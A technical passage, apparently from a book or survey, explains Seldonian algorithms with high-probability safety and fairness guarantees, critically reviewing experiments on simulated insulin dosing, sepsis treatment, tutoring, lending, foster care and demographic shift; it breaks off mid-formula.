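Thomas and colleagues ran their experiment in the type 1 diabetes simulator developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical tests of insulin control, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The simulated patient, adult#003, ate three meals a day of random sizes at random times.

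The quasi-Seldonian algorithm and an unconstrained version, which returned the candidate with the best estimated objective, each ran in 200 trials, with between 5 and 365 days of records. The unconstrained version always changed the policy. With little data it often made low blood sugar more common, and it needed about 75 days of records before this happened in fewer than 5% of trials. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm did not make low blood sugar more common in any trial. It accepted its first changes after about one month of data, and by about five months it accepted a change in every trial. An earlier version, in the 2017 preprint, had needed three to six months.

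The algorithm had no failures in 200 trials, so its true failure rate at a given amount of data is at most 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The constraint also caused little delay, because the algorithm began to accept changes frequently at about 75 days, just when the unconstrained version became reliable. A doctor with a single patient could not have known when the unconstrained version had become reliable.

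The algorithm's safety was not due to its starting range. That range included settings near a CR of 8.5 that often caused hypoglycaemia, and the unconstrained version chose from the same 27 candidates. To reduce noise, the algorithm also used predictions from a second simulated patient, whose best settings would have been dangerous for adult#003. Without these predictions, its error rate rose but stayed far below 5%.

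This result is weaker evidence for needing a separate constraint than it seems. For adult#003, every candidate that improved the objective did so by reducing low blood sugar, while slightly increasing high blood sugar. Improving the objective therefore also meant meeting the constraint, and the unconstrained version failed because its estimates were noisy. An algorithm that guaranteed only an improvement in the objective, like those for advertising, would also have prevented the harm.

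### Other constraints and other patients

Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with other constraints, using 32 trials for each. When the constraint covered only the time spent below 70 mg/dL, the algorithm needed more data, probably because most days include little time below that level.

A constraint on time spent above 180 mg/dL conflicted with the objective. All 27 candidates either increased that time or lowered the objective, and the algorithm returned NSF in every trial. Thomas and colleagues call this ideal behaviour, but the algorithm they print doesn't guarantee it, because none of its four steps compares a candidate's objective with that of the starting policy. With enough data, a candidate that reduced high blood sugar by giving more insulin could pass the test, and the algorithm could return it because few others passed, even though it caused more hypoglycaemia. A user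 can prevent this by adding a second constraint that the objective must not fall.

They then tested all ten adults in the simulator, using the same starting range for each, although it suited some badly. The failure rate stayed well below 5% under each constraint, while the unconstrained version often failed. However, even no failures in a patient's 32 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8.9%. For eight of the ten adults, no candidate could improve the objective without increasing high blood sugar, so the algorithm usually returned NSF when the constraint ruled out that increase.

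Low and high blood sugar don't always trade off against each other. When adult#003 started from a much worse range, with CR between 20 and 30 and CF between 5 and 10, the algorithm reduced both. This shows that it can correct a bad policy, but also that a bad starting policy makes the constraint easy to satisfy. Even the main experiment compared candidates with random draws from a range that included dangerous settings, so a candidate could beat the average of those draws and still be worse than a single pair chosen by a good doctor.

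### From the simulator to the clinic

Simulation helps to rule out bad designs, but good results in a simulator do not guarantee good results in people, according to *Diabetes Technology*. Version 3.2 of the simulator, which Thomas and colleagues used, assumes that the body responds to insulin in the same way all day, according to *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients*. The response actually varies, which a later version models. A real patient's response may also drift over months of data collection, whereas the tests assume that all the days come from one distribution.

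The t-test is another weakness. With δ divided by 28, each bound relies on the outer 0.2% of the t distribution, where the theory can be least accurate if the sample mean has a skewed distribution. The guarantee also covers only the new policy. While the records are being collected, the patient uses random settings from the starting range, including the dangerous ones.

Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and say that nobody should use the algorithm as it stands to treat patients. They list what a team of computer scientists and medical researchers would have to do first:

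1. Use a more realistic dosing policy. It might also adjust the target and the background dose between meals, and take account of exercise and of insulin still active from earlier injections.
2. Choose a Seldonian algorithm that suits this policy. If the policy is a neural network, for example, testing one candidate on held-out data might work better.
3. Decide how much clarity to give up for performance. A doctor can read a range of CR and CF, but not a long list of network weights.
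4. Choose the objective, including how steeply the penalty grows and whether some readings near the target should carry none.
5. Define the undesirable behaviour, for example whether slightly more mild hypoglycaemia is acceptable in return for much less high blood sugar.
6. Run further simulations with all these choices in place, and add details such as exercise and the delay before a sensor registers a dose.

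### Protecting several measures at once

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extended the relative constraint to every measure the user cares about. SPIBB, or safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, is an earlier method that changes a policy only where the records give enough information. The user assigns a weight to each measure, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum while aiming to keep each measure at least as good as under the old policy. If the user chooses the weights badly, the new policy may miss possible improvements but should not make any measure worse.

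The method first builds a model of the environment from the records, with a finite number of situations and actions. In each situation x, the new policy must satisfy two conditions. According to the model, it must not do worse than the old policy on any measure. It must also stay close to the old policy wherever data are scarce:

Σ e(x, a) × |new(a) − old(a)| ≤ ε

The sum is over the actions a. The error bound e(x, a) is large if the records contain few examples of action a in situation x, so the policy can barely change there. In this method, ε is a limit on how much the policy may change, not a tolerance for harm.

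With probability at least 1 − δ, every measure is then at most ε × v_max / (1 − γ) below its value under the old policy. v_max is the largest possible value of a measure, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. This guarantee is very loose. With the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, an ε of 0.01 permits a loss of v_max, which is half the largest possible loss. With an ε of 0.1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so it rules out nothing.

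The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments. Satija and colleagues tested it on 100 random grids in which an agent had to reach a goal quickly while avoiding pits. With δ = 0.1, the method kept its failure rate below 10% with any amount of data. So did a version of the advertising algorithms that used one importance-sampling test per measure. Once ε was tuned, SPIBB improved on the old policy more than that version did with the same data. Methods that dropped the closeness condition often failed when data were scarce.

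They also applied it to records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy chose doses of fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The two measures were survival, scored from −100 to 100, and a penalty for treatments that appeared fewer than ten times in the training records. The table shows the estimates when the user weighted only survival.

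| Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| No constraints | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Model's no-harm condition only | 91.6 | 15.2 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Importance-sampling tests | 66.0 | 13.4 |

The unconstrained policy's score of 97.7, the highest, is hard to believe because it would mean that almost every patient survived. In 722 of the model's 750 situations, clinicians usually gave no vasopressors. The unconstrained policy recommended them in 562 of those 722, often in large doses. A SPIBB policy that gave equal weight to both measures recommended them in 93, and its estimated survival score was 86.8.

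The unconstrained method did just as well with equal weights, although Satija and colleagues say such convenient weights are rare. They also warn that these scores are estimates from old records and that the policies are not ready for use. If doctors acted on signs that the records omit, a treatment can look better or worse than it is.

### Medical research since 2025

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) also uses sepsis as its example and sets an upper limit on a policy's expected safety cost over a course of treatment. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) proves that a policy learned from a limited set of patient records stays within its safety limits with high probability. But its experiments use a constant instead of the safety margin estimated from data, so they don't directly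 test that guarantee.

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) addresses a single decision, whether to treat a person. If the user sets a limit of 2%, the expected number of people harmed by the treatment among 1,000 new patients is at most 20. This is a limit on an average, not a Seldonian constraint.

Much of the research on adjusting insulin doses still takes place in simulators. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from January 2026, tested a learned controller on ten simulated adults and ten simulated children. But some systems have reached patients. In randomised trials with hospitalised type 2 patients, AI tools for adjusting insulin did no worse than expert endocrinologists, according to *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care*.

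The clinical trial closest to the experiment with adult#003 tested ABC4D, a calculator that adapts mealtime doses to people with type 1 diabetes by comparing new situations with past ones. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review from October 2026, reports that ABC4D was safe and that the 33 participants did about as well with it as with an ordinary calculator. They accepted 79% of its recommended doses, compared with 94% of the ordinary calculator's.

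Adult#003 always injected the recommended dose. Real patients' records would include doses they had changed, but a Seldonian algorithm could still learn from those records. Its guarantee would then hold only if patients responded to a new policy's recommendations as they had responded to the same recommendations in the past.

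## Tutoring, lending and decisions whose effects come later

The insulin constraint limits what happens to the patient, while the fairness definitions for student grades only compare a classifier's predictions between groups. When an institution acts on those predictions, the effects on people may last for years, and a group can end up worse off even if the classifier satisfies the fairness definition.

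Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, demonstrated this with a model of lending. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default, so the expected change from a loan is

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

where p is the probability of repayment. Suppose that repayment adds 50 points and a default takes away 100. A loan then helps the borrower on average only if p is above two thirds. If the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it makes a profit only if p is above 80%.

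Take 100 applicants from group A. For 20 of them p is 0.9, for another 20 it is 0.7, and for the remaining 60 it is 0.4. The bank approves the best risks first:

| Applicants approved | Average score change in group A | Bank's profit from group A |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +7 | 10 |
| 40 | +8 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | −40 |
| 80 | −8 | −80 |

Without a fairness constraint, the bank approves 20 applicants and group A's average score rises by 7 points. Suppose that nine in ten applicants belong to group B, where p is 0.9 for 80 people in every 100 and 0.4 for the rest. The bank approves 80% of group B. Under demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, its most profitable choice is to approve 80% of group A too, and group A's average score falls by 8 points. Under equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay, the bank approves about 86% of group A,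 and the group's average score falls by about 10 points.

In other populations the same definitions help. For example, approving 40 applicants is better for group A than approving 20. Liu and colleagues found that both definitions can raise or lower a group's average score, and that neither is always safer. In their model, maximising profit alone never lowers the average as long as the bank needs a higher repayment probability to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a higher score. They also found that fairness constraints are more likely to help when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because it then lends that group too little.

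Fairer lending can also benefit the bank. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied applicants just below the cut-off, who cost the bank little if it accepts them and may return with better scores. In their analysis of US credit data, a bank that gave fairness little or no weight could end up with a policy that was worse for itself, less fair, or both, than if it had given fairness more weight.

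These results rely on a formula for how a loan changes a borrower's score. A lender that doesn't know the formula has to learn the effects from its records.

### One decision per person

In a contextual bandit problem, an algorithm uses information about each person to make one decision about them, and observes only the outcome of that decision. If a tutoring program shows a student one explanation, nobody learns how the student would have done with another.

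Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) presented RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for this problem, in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*. It learns from records made under an older policy and uses importance sampling, with one weight per record, to estimate outcomes under a new one. RobinHood looks for the policy with the best average outcome, using 40% of the records for candidate selection and 60% for the safety test. As with the grade classifiers, the user writes each constraint as a formula, and the safety test combines confidence intervals for the formula's parts.

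Users can write constraints on decisions, such as equal approval rates, or on outcomes. They can also compare a group's outcome with the best that any available policy could achieve for it. Metevier and colleagues give the example of a program that teaches people in Maryland and Mississippi to manage money. Average income was about $76,000 in Maryland and $41,000 in Mississippi, and no tutorial could close that gap. Instead of requiring equal incomes, a user could require that people in each state end up within $500 of the best result possible there.

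This constraint requires an upper bound on the performance of the best policy, and nobody knows which policy that is. RobinHood can compute an upper bound for every policy and take the highest. The failure probability stays at δ despite the many bounds, because the highest bound is too low only if the bound for the best policy is too low. Errors in the other bounds can only make the test stricter.

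Users who write their own formulas can also write the wrong one. Equalised odds compares women's false positive rate with men's, and women's true positive rate with men's. The formula printed by Metevier and colleagues instead compares each group's false positive rate with the other group's true positive rate. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. This satisfies equalised odds, but the printed formula gives a disparity of 1.2. Approving people by coin toss gives a disparity of 0, so a Seldonian algorithm enforcing the printed formula would rate the coin toss as fairer than the lender's decisions.

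### The tutoring, lending and recidivism experiments

Metevier and colleagues invented an arithmetic operation for the tutoring experiment. It divides the first number by ten, rounds the result up and multiplies it by the second number, so 16 and 4 give 8. Participants read a tutorial on the operation and answered ten questions. Of the three tutorials, one was clear, one was confusing, and one gave men a clear definition and women a wrong one. The constraints compared each gender's expected score under the new policy with that gender's average in the records.

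One version of the experiment had 1,988 participants and two tutorials, and men and women counted about equally. The other had 2,581 participants and all three tutorials, and the researchers reweighted the data to represent a population that was 80% male. That weighting can lead an algorithm that maximises the average score to choose the biased tutorial. For example, if the clear tutorial gave everyone an average of 7, and the biased one gave men 8.5 and women 2, the biased tutorial would have the higher overall average, at 7.2.

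The researchers compared RobinHood with Offset Tree and POEM, two methods that maximise the average outcome and ignore fairness, and with a naive version of RobinHood with no safety test. In the mostly male population, the failure rates of the methods without fairness constraints did not fall as the data grew, while RobinHood kept its failure rate at an acceptable level. RobinHood was quasi-Seldonian in this experiment because its confidence intervals came from the bootstrap.

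The lending experiment used a standard set of German credit records, with up to 400 applicants for training and 50 trials. The constraint allowed approval rates for men and women to differ by at most 23 percentage points. With more data, RobinHood's policies achieved nearly the same average outcome as those of Offset Tree and the naive version. But the rival methods also soon returned policies that met the limit, because the most profitable policies happened to be fair. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the value of the safety test.

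It also had too little data for a strict guarantee. With 400 applicants, the safety test uses 240. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margins for the two approval rates add up to at least 25 points, which is more than the tolerance. Even a policy with no measured gap would fail with those margins, so any policy that passed must have been tested with an approximate bound, presumably the t-test.

Another comparison used the same credit data to simulate outcomes, and included methods that learn while making decisions. The constraint set a limit of 0.8 on disparate impact, the ratio of the two approval rates. RobinHood again stayed within its allowed failure rate of 5%. Metevier and colleagues say the comparison was not entirely fair, because RobinHood learns from a fixed set of records.

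The recidivism experiment used records of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had released, with a constraint that compared decisions about white defendants with those about another racial group. Metevier and colleagues report that, in all three applications, RobinHood found policies that met the constraints and performed about as well as its rivals' policies.

In reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected to calling the policies "fair", since fairness also depends on how people build and use a model. Metevier and colleagues agreed to claim only that the policies satisfy the user's constraints. Another reviewer suggested returning a policy that decides at random instead of NSF. The researchers replied that this might suit some applications, but that the user should choose. Random choice gives both groups the same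 chance of each decision, but not the same outcome. In the tutoring experiment with three tutorials, for example, it would give a third of the women a wrong definition.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) says that RobinHood's search method is hard to apply to large data sets with many variables, and that RobinHood's guarantee may make it too conservative.

### Limiting harm to later outcomes

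Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, applied the same approach to classifiers whose predictions affect people later. Their algorithm, ELF, looks for an accurate classifier under a constraint for each group:

g(θ) = τ − average later outcome in the group under θ

A higher outcome is better, and τ is the lowest acceptable average. A bank might measure applicants' savings rate two years after its decision and set τ to the group's average savings rate in the existing records. Each record contains the applicant's features and group, whether they repaid, the old model's prediction, and the later outcome. ELF also requires the old model's probability of making that prediction.

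The estimate multiplies each recorded outcome by new(ŷ | x) / old(ŷ | x), the probability of prediction ŷ under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Consider the people in a group who share the same features x, and let m(ŷ) be the average later outcome among those who received prediction ŷ. As in the advertising example, the old probabilities cancel, so the average weighted outcome for these people is

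Σ new(ŷ | x) × m(ŷ)

The sum over the possible predictions is what these people would experience on average under the new model. Averaging it over everyone in the group gives the quantity in the constraint.

This works under three assumptions. The old model must have based its predictions on x alone, or else old(ŷ | x) would not be the right probability for everyone with those features. A prediction must have the same effect whichever model makes it, so that m(ŷ) stays the same. And the old model must have had some chance of making every prediction the new one might make, or the formula would divide by zero.

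ELF then subtracts each weighted outcome from τ and computes a Hoeffding or t bound on held-out data. Weber and colleagues prove that it violates each constraint with probability at most δ, and that with enough data it will almost certainly return an acceptable model if one exists that is clearly within the limits. Two details need care:

- The proof treats τ as a fixed number. If τ is the old model's average in a sample, it may be too low by chance, and a model that passes could be slightly worse than the old one. The insulin algorithm avoids this by also computing a bound for the starting policy.
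- The printed procedure for several constraints runs the test over all the records, evidently by mistake, since the proof uses only held-out data. A programmer who copied it would test the candidate partly on the data that had selected it.

### The foster-care experiment

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in the US foster care system. The classifier used five features to predict whether someone would have a full-time job after leaving care. Such a prediction could affect people later if, for example, it influenced who received financial aid. The constraints required that neither white nor Black youths do worse on average than under the old model, with δ = 0.1 for each group.

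The features came from real records, but the researchers altered the job labels and invented the later outcome:

later outcome = α × prediction + (1 − α) × random value

The prediction is 1 for a job and 0 for no job. The random value averages 2 for white youths and 1 for Black youths. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the prediction matters. It is 0.9 in the main results.

ELF never returned a model with fewer than 1,000 records, but it returned one in 91% of trials with 4,096. In 500 trials at each data size, it never returned a model that violated a constraint. With 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for the other methods, and the difference shrank as the data grew. The researchers had also required an accuracy of at least 75%.

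The comparison methods were ordinary logistic regression, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and the quasi-Seldonian classifiers from the grade problem, which enforced fairness definitions on predictions. All of them always violated the constraint for Black youths, and they violated the constraint for white youths often or always.

This result is less striking than it sounds, because the random value has the same average whatever the model predicts. A group's average outcome therefore depends only on how often the model predicts a job. Apart from sampling error in τ, a model satisfies the constraint if it predicts a job for that group at least as often as the old model did, so a classifier that predicted a job for everyone would pass. The rival algorithms were not given this constraint, so there was no reason to expect their models to meet it. The experiment shows that ELF's statistical test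 works, but it provides no evidence about how predictions really affect young people leaving care.

When α is small, the prediction's effect is hard to distinguish from the random value, so ELF needed more data to return a model. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 84% as α approached zero, but it never violated a constraint.

### Past decisions that left nothing to chance

Weber and colleagues defend their assumption about past probabilities by pointing out that many classifiers, including most neural networks, give every label a probability above zero. But calculating a probability for each label is different from choosing a label at random. A lender might calculate a 70% chance of repayment for an applicant and approve everyone above 60%. This applicant's probability of approval is then 1, not 0.7. Lenders also have good reason to use fixed cut-offs. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any approval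 rate, a cut-off produces both the highest profit and the best average outcome for the group.

If every past decision followed a fixed rule, the records contain no evidence of what a different decision would have done. Suppose a bank denied loans to everyone with a score below 600, and a new model would approve them all. Every record for these applicants is a denial, which the new model would never make, so every weight is zero. If the outcome is the change in credit score, the estimated effect on these applicants is zero, and the model could pass the test even if their scores would really fall by 40 points on average. If the outcome is the credit score itself, the estimate is still zero, which is hundreds of points too low, and the algorithm will probably return NSF. The error is dangerous when zero is better than the true value.

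ELF rules this out by considering only models whose predictions the old model could also have made. If the old model was deterministic, it is the only model ELF can consider. A NeurIPS reviewer raised the same issue about RobinHood, whose main text had not mentioned this requirement.

Very small probabilities meet the requirement but need much more data. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the user wants a Hoeffding margin of 0.05 at δ = 0.05. If the old model made each prediction with a probability of at least 0.5, the test needs about 2,400 held-out records from the group. If some predictions had a probability of only 0.01, it needs about 6 million. The bounds by Wan and colleagues for single decisions allow weights of any size and could help, but no weight exists when the old model's probability is zero.

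A lender could create usable records by deliberately deciding at random. Valdrighi and colleagues note that this can raise ethical concerns, and give the example of granting bail by coin toss. A bank might limit the randomness to applicants close to the cut-off, where it is least sure what to do. The records would then support new decisions only about those applicants.

### Past probabilities that nobody recorded

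If the old policy involved chance but nobody logged the probabilities, the user can estimate them from how often similar people received each decision, but the guarantee then depends on these estimates. Suppose the bank approved 80% of a group, approval raised savings by 10 points on average, and denial left them unchanged. If the user believes that the bank approved only 50%, each approval gets a weight of 2 instead of 1.25 when evaluating a new model that approves everyone. The estimated benefit is then 0.8 × 2 × 10 = 16 points instead of 10. If the required benefit is at least 12 points, the new model should fail the safety test. More data makes it more likely to pass, because the confidence margin shrinks while the error from the wrong weights remains.

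Loan officers who override a model create the same problem. If they approve applicants who seem reliable in an interview, the probability of approval depends on something that isn't in the records. Approved applicants may do well because of that reliability and not because of the loan. ELF assumes that the old model used only the recorded features, which excludes this case.

Some methods, such as the value-function intervals by Feng and colleagues, do not use the probabilities with which past decisions were made. For a single decision, they predict the outcome directly from a person's features and the decision. Unrecorded reasons for past decisions can still distort this prediction.

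### Outcomes that stand in for welfare

Even with perfect records, the constraint protects only the outcome that the user measures. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) points out that Liu and colleagues use credit scores as a proxy for financial well-being. A credit score predicts repayment, so a family that skips meals to keep up with its payments may have an excellent score. The savings rate has the opposite problem, because a borrower who pays for training may save less for two years but be better off afterwards.

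Valdrighi and colleagues show that a measure can improve because people are doing worse. Suppose a bank measures its accuracy by counting mistakes, including rejections of people who would have repaid. If a borrower defaults and becomes much less likely to repay a future loan, the bank can reject them next time with little risk of a mistake. Its accuracy improves, although the borrower is worse off. A fairness measure that counts only wrongful rejections can also mislead, because if rejection damages people's finances enough, fewer remain qualified and fewer rejections count as wrongful.

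Weber and colleagues reply that ELF works with any outcome that someone can observe and quantify, including broader measures than savings. Users can add constraints for several outcomes, and the researchers describe how to limit the median or the average of the worst cases, so that large gains for a few people don't hide losses for others. The user still has to decide which outcome matters. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) used data from a million students to assess 43,000 hints and other forms of help in an online tutoring system. They found trade-offs between policies optimised for different goals.

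Measures closer to welfare often take longer to observe. A bank that waits two years for savings data learns how the decisions it made two years ago affected people, and those who closed their accounts may be missing from the records. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of a prediction can change during the wait, and that their guarantee holds only if those effects stay the same.

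## Using a classifier on a population that has changed

While a bank waits two years for savings data, its applicants may change. Every safety test so far assumes that the model will be used on people from the same distribution as the held-out data. If the population changes, δ no longer limits the probability of returning an unacceptable model, and collecting more data from the old population doesn't help.

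A change in the proportions of different groups can be enough. Suppose a university allows a classifier's positive rates for men and women to differ by at most 15 percentage points. Half of its applicants come from state schools and half from private schools, with as many men as women in each half. The classifier predicts success for these shares of applicants:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| State schools | 40% | 20% |
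| Private schools | 70% | 70% |

Overall, it predicts success for 55% of men and 45% of women. This 10-point gap is within the limit, so with enough data the classifier passes. The next year, 90% of applicants come from state schools. The classifier now predicts success for 43% of men and 25% of women, and the 18-point gap exceeds the limit. Only the proportion of applicants from each kind of school has changed. The gap equals 20 points multiplied by the share of state-school applicants, so the classifier is unacceptable whenever that share exceeds 75%.

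If each gender kept its mix of schools and only the proportion of men to women changed, the gap would stay at 10 points, because demographic parity compares rates within each gender. The risk here comes from changes in the mix of schools, which the constraint doesn't include.

### Correcting for new proportions

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms for this problem. Shifty assumes that the proportions of certain groups change while the distribution of features and labels within each group stays the same. In the example, the groups are the two kinds of school.

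If the university knows the new proportions, the test can weight each held-out record by its group's new share divided by its old share. With 90% of applicants from state schools, the weights are 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for state schools and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for private schools. The weighted positive rate for men is then

0.5 × 1.8 × 40% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 70% = 43%

which is the correct rate for the new population. This is importance sampling again, with group proportions in place of a policy's action probabilities. The safety test then computes its upper bound from the weighted records.

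Suppose the held-out data contain 2,000 men and 2,000 women and show exactly the rates in the table above. With δ = 0.05, a t-test on the difference gives these results:

| Share from state schools | Weighted gap | Upper bound on the gap | Answer at a limit of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 13.1 | Model returned |
| 60% | 12 | 14.9 | Model returned |
| 70% | 14 | 17.0 | NSF |
| 90% | 18 | 21.8 | NSF |

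More often, the university knows only a range for the new share. Shifty finds the highest upper bound across all shares in that range and returns the classifier only if this bound is within the limit. A university that expects between 40% and 60% of applicants to come from state schools would get the classifier, while one that allows for up to 70% would get NSF.

The algorithm covers infinitely many possible shares without having to divide δ among them, because only the bound for the true share has to hold. Similarly, only one bound has to hold when RobinHood bounds the best available policy. In this example, the worst case is always at one end of the range. With many groups, the algorithm has to search for the worst combination of proportions, and if the search misses it, the bound may be too low.

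Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Brazilian student records and on Adult, a standard set of US census records for predicting income. They used demographic parity and disparate impact as constraints, and tested both cases where the new population's demographic proportions were known and cases where only their ranges were known. They reported that Shifty's models stayed fair after a demographic shift, unlike those of existing methods, and that with enough data Shifty was as accurate as the existing methods.

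Two teams later repeated the experiments. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, obtained similar results using the original code. Buchner and colleagues confirmed the fairness guarantee but could not confirm that it came without a loss of accuracy. They also point out that Shifty and the competing algorithms used different classifiers and optimisation methods, which makes their accuracy hard to compare.

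The other team, Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, added a new data set and a different type of classifier. According to a summary published with their code, Shifty never returned an unfair model and was about 3% less accurate than other fairness algorithms. They did not find enough evidence that more training data stops Shifty from returning NSF. Both teams' results support the guarantee, but they leave its drawbacks less certain than the original paper suggested.

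### When people within a group change

Shifty's assumption fails if the state-school applicants themselves change. Suppose they learn that the university relies on exam scores, and many of the men take a preparation course. The positive rate for state-school men rises from 40% to 55%, and the overall gap between men and women rises from 10 to 17.5 points. The share of state-school applicants hasn't changed, so a range for that share does not account for the wider gap.

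Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, classify changes by which part of the distribution moves:

- In covariate shift, people's features change, but people with the same features succeed as often as before.
- In label shift, the success rate changes, but the features of successful and unsuccessful people stay the same.
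- In concept shift, the relation between features and outcomes changes.

They say that most real changes combine several types.

Whether a change matters depends on the constraint. If professors start grading more generously, a GPA of 3.0 no longer means the same thing. The classifier's predictions for new applicants stay the same, and so does the gap in positive rates, but the false negative rates may change. A classifier that met a limit on those rates could then violate it.

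Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, ask how unfair a given classifier could become if each group's distribution moves by no more than a stated amount. For demographic parity between men (M) and women (W), their bound is:

new gap ≤ old gap + √(β_M (1 − β_M) B_M) + √(β_W (1 − β_W) B_W)

Here β is a group's positive rate before the change. Each person in the old group has a weight equal to the frequency of their features in the new group divided by the frequency in the old group. B is the largest variance of these weights that the user considers possible. The formula holds because the change in a group's positive rate equals the covariance between the weights and the predictions, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations.

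The bound covers many more changes than Shifty does, and is much looser as a result. If the share of state-school applicants rises from 50% to 60%, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8, and their variance is 0.04. With B = 0.04 for both genders, the formula adds about 10 points for each, so the gap could grow from 10 to 30 points. Under Shifty's assumption it grows only to 12. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the classifier accepts the men who become more common and rejects the women who do.

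The bound also depends on the true old gap, which is unknown, so a Seldonian test would have to use an upper bound computed from held-out data instead. With a tolerance of 15 points and positive rates near 50%, the test in this example would return NSF even if the old gap were zero.

### People who react to the classifier

Chen and colleagues apply their bound to people who try to improve their features in response to the classifier. In their model, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier accepts everyone above a threshold. People within a distance m below the threshold try to raise their scores, and those closest to it are the most likely to succeed. With a threshold of 0.5 and m = 0.1, half of the people in this band succeed, so the group's acceptance rate rises by 5 percentage points.

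If only one group can do this, the gap can grow by 5 points. The formula printed for this case allows only 1.7, so it must be wrong. It appears to be missing the square root from the general bound, which would allow 12.9.

This calculation works because the researchers specified exactly how people react. A university can't determine m from records made before applicants knew about the classifier. Some applicants may also react by really improving, which would increase the number who are qualified.

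To test the bounds on real changes, Chen and colleagues used about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. Their classifiers predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. They tested classifiers trained on one state's data on other states, and classifiers trained on 2014 data on the same state in 2018. Differences between states looked more like covariate shift, and changes over time more like label shift, but neither assumption held exactly.

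For changes over time, the label-shift bound overestimated the growth in the gap but stayed within the same order of magnitude. For differences between states, the covariate-shift bound for demographic parity was useful only at some acceptance thresholds. The researchers warn that users can't simply combine the two bounds when both kinds of shift occur.

### Which fairness definitions survive a change in success rates

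Label shift affects only some definitions of fairness. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where success rates change by different amounts in different groups. They assume that, within each group, the feature distributions of successful and unsuccessful people each stay the same. A fixed classifier's true and false positive rates then do not change within any group, so a classifier that satisfies equalised odds before the shift still satisfies it afterwards.

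Demographic parity has no such protection, because a group's positive rate depends on how many of its members succeed:

positive rate = success rate × true positive rate + (1 − success rate) × false positive rate

The classifier in an earlier example approves 80% of the students who will reach a GPA of 3.0 and 30% of those who won't. In that example, 60% of women and 40% of men reach a 3.0. The table shows what happens if the women's rate rises to 75% and the men's stays the same.

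| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in true or false positive rates | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in positive rates | 10 points | 17.5 points |
| Approved women who succeed | 80% | 89% |
| Approved men who succeed | 64% | 64% |

The classifier now breaks a 15-point limit on demographic parity, and the reliability of its approvals differs even more between the two groups than before. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can satisfy exact demographic parity both before and after the population changes only if the changes in the two groups' success rates are in a particular ratio. If the classifier separates successful from unsuccessful people equally well in both groups, both success rates must change by the same number of points. Allowing a tolerance makes this requirement less strict, because the gap may stay within the limit when success rates change only slightly.

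The result for equalised odds doesn't cover every change in a population. If more applicants come from state schools, the typical features of successful women may change, and the classifier's true positive rate for women may change as a result.

Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction for users who need demographic parity. It requires records from the new population but not their outcomes. The correction estimates each group's new success rate from these records, adjusts the predicted probabilities, and chooses a new acceptance threshold for each group. On the Adult data, it reduced the gap in acceptance rates between groups from 18.9 to 1.3 points, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. In a simulation, restoring demographic parity raised the gap in equalised odds from about 0.03 to 0.15.

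The researchers constructed the shifts in these experiments so that their assumption held. The results therefore show that the formulas and the correction work when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds in real populations.

### Guarantees over a range of group proportions

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, consider changes in the proportions of the protected groups themselves. These leave the demographic parity gap unchanged but can move the overall acceptance rate. In their example, a classifier accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other. If the second group makes up a share π of the population, the overall rate is

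0.8 − 0.4π

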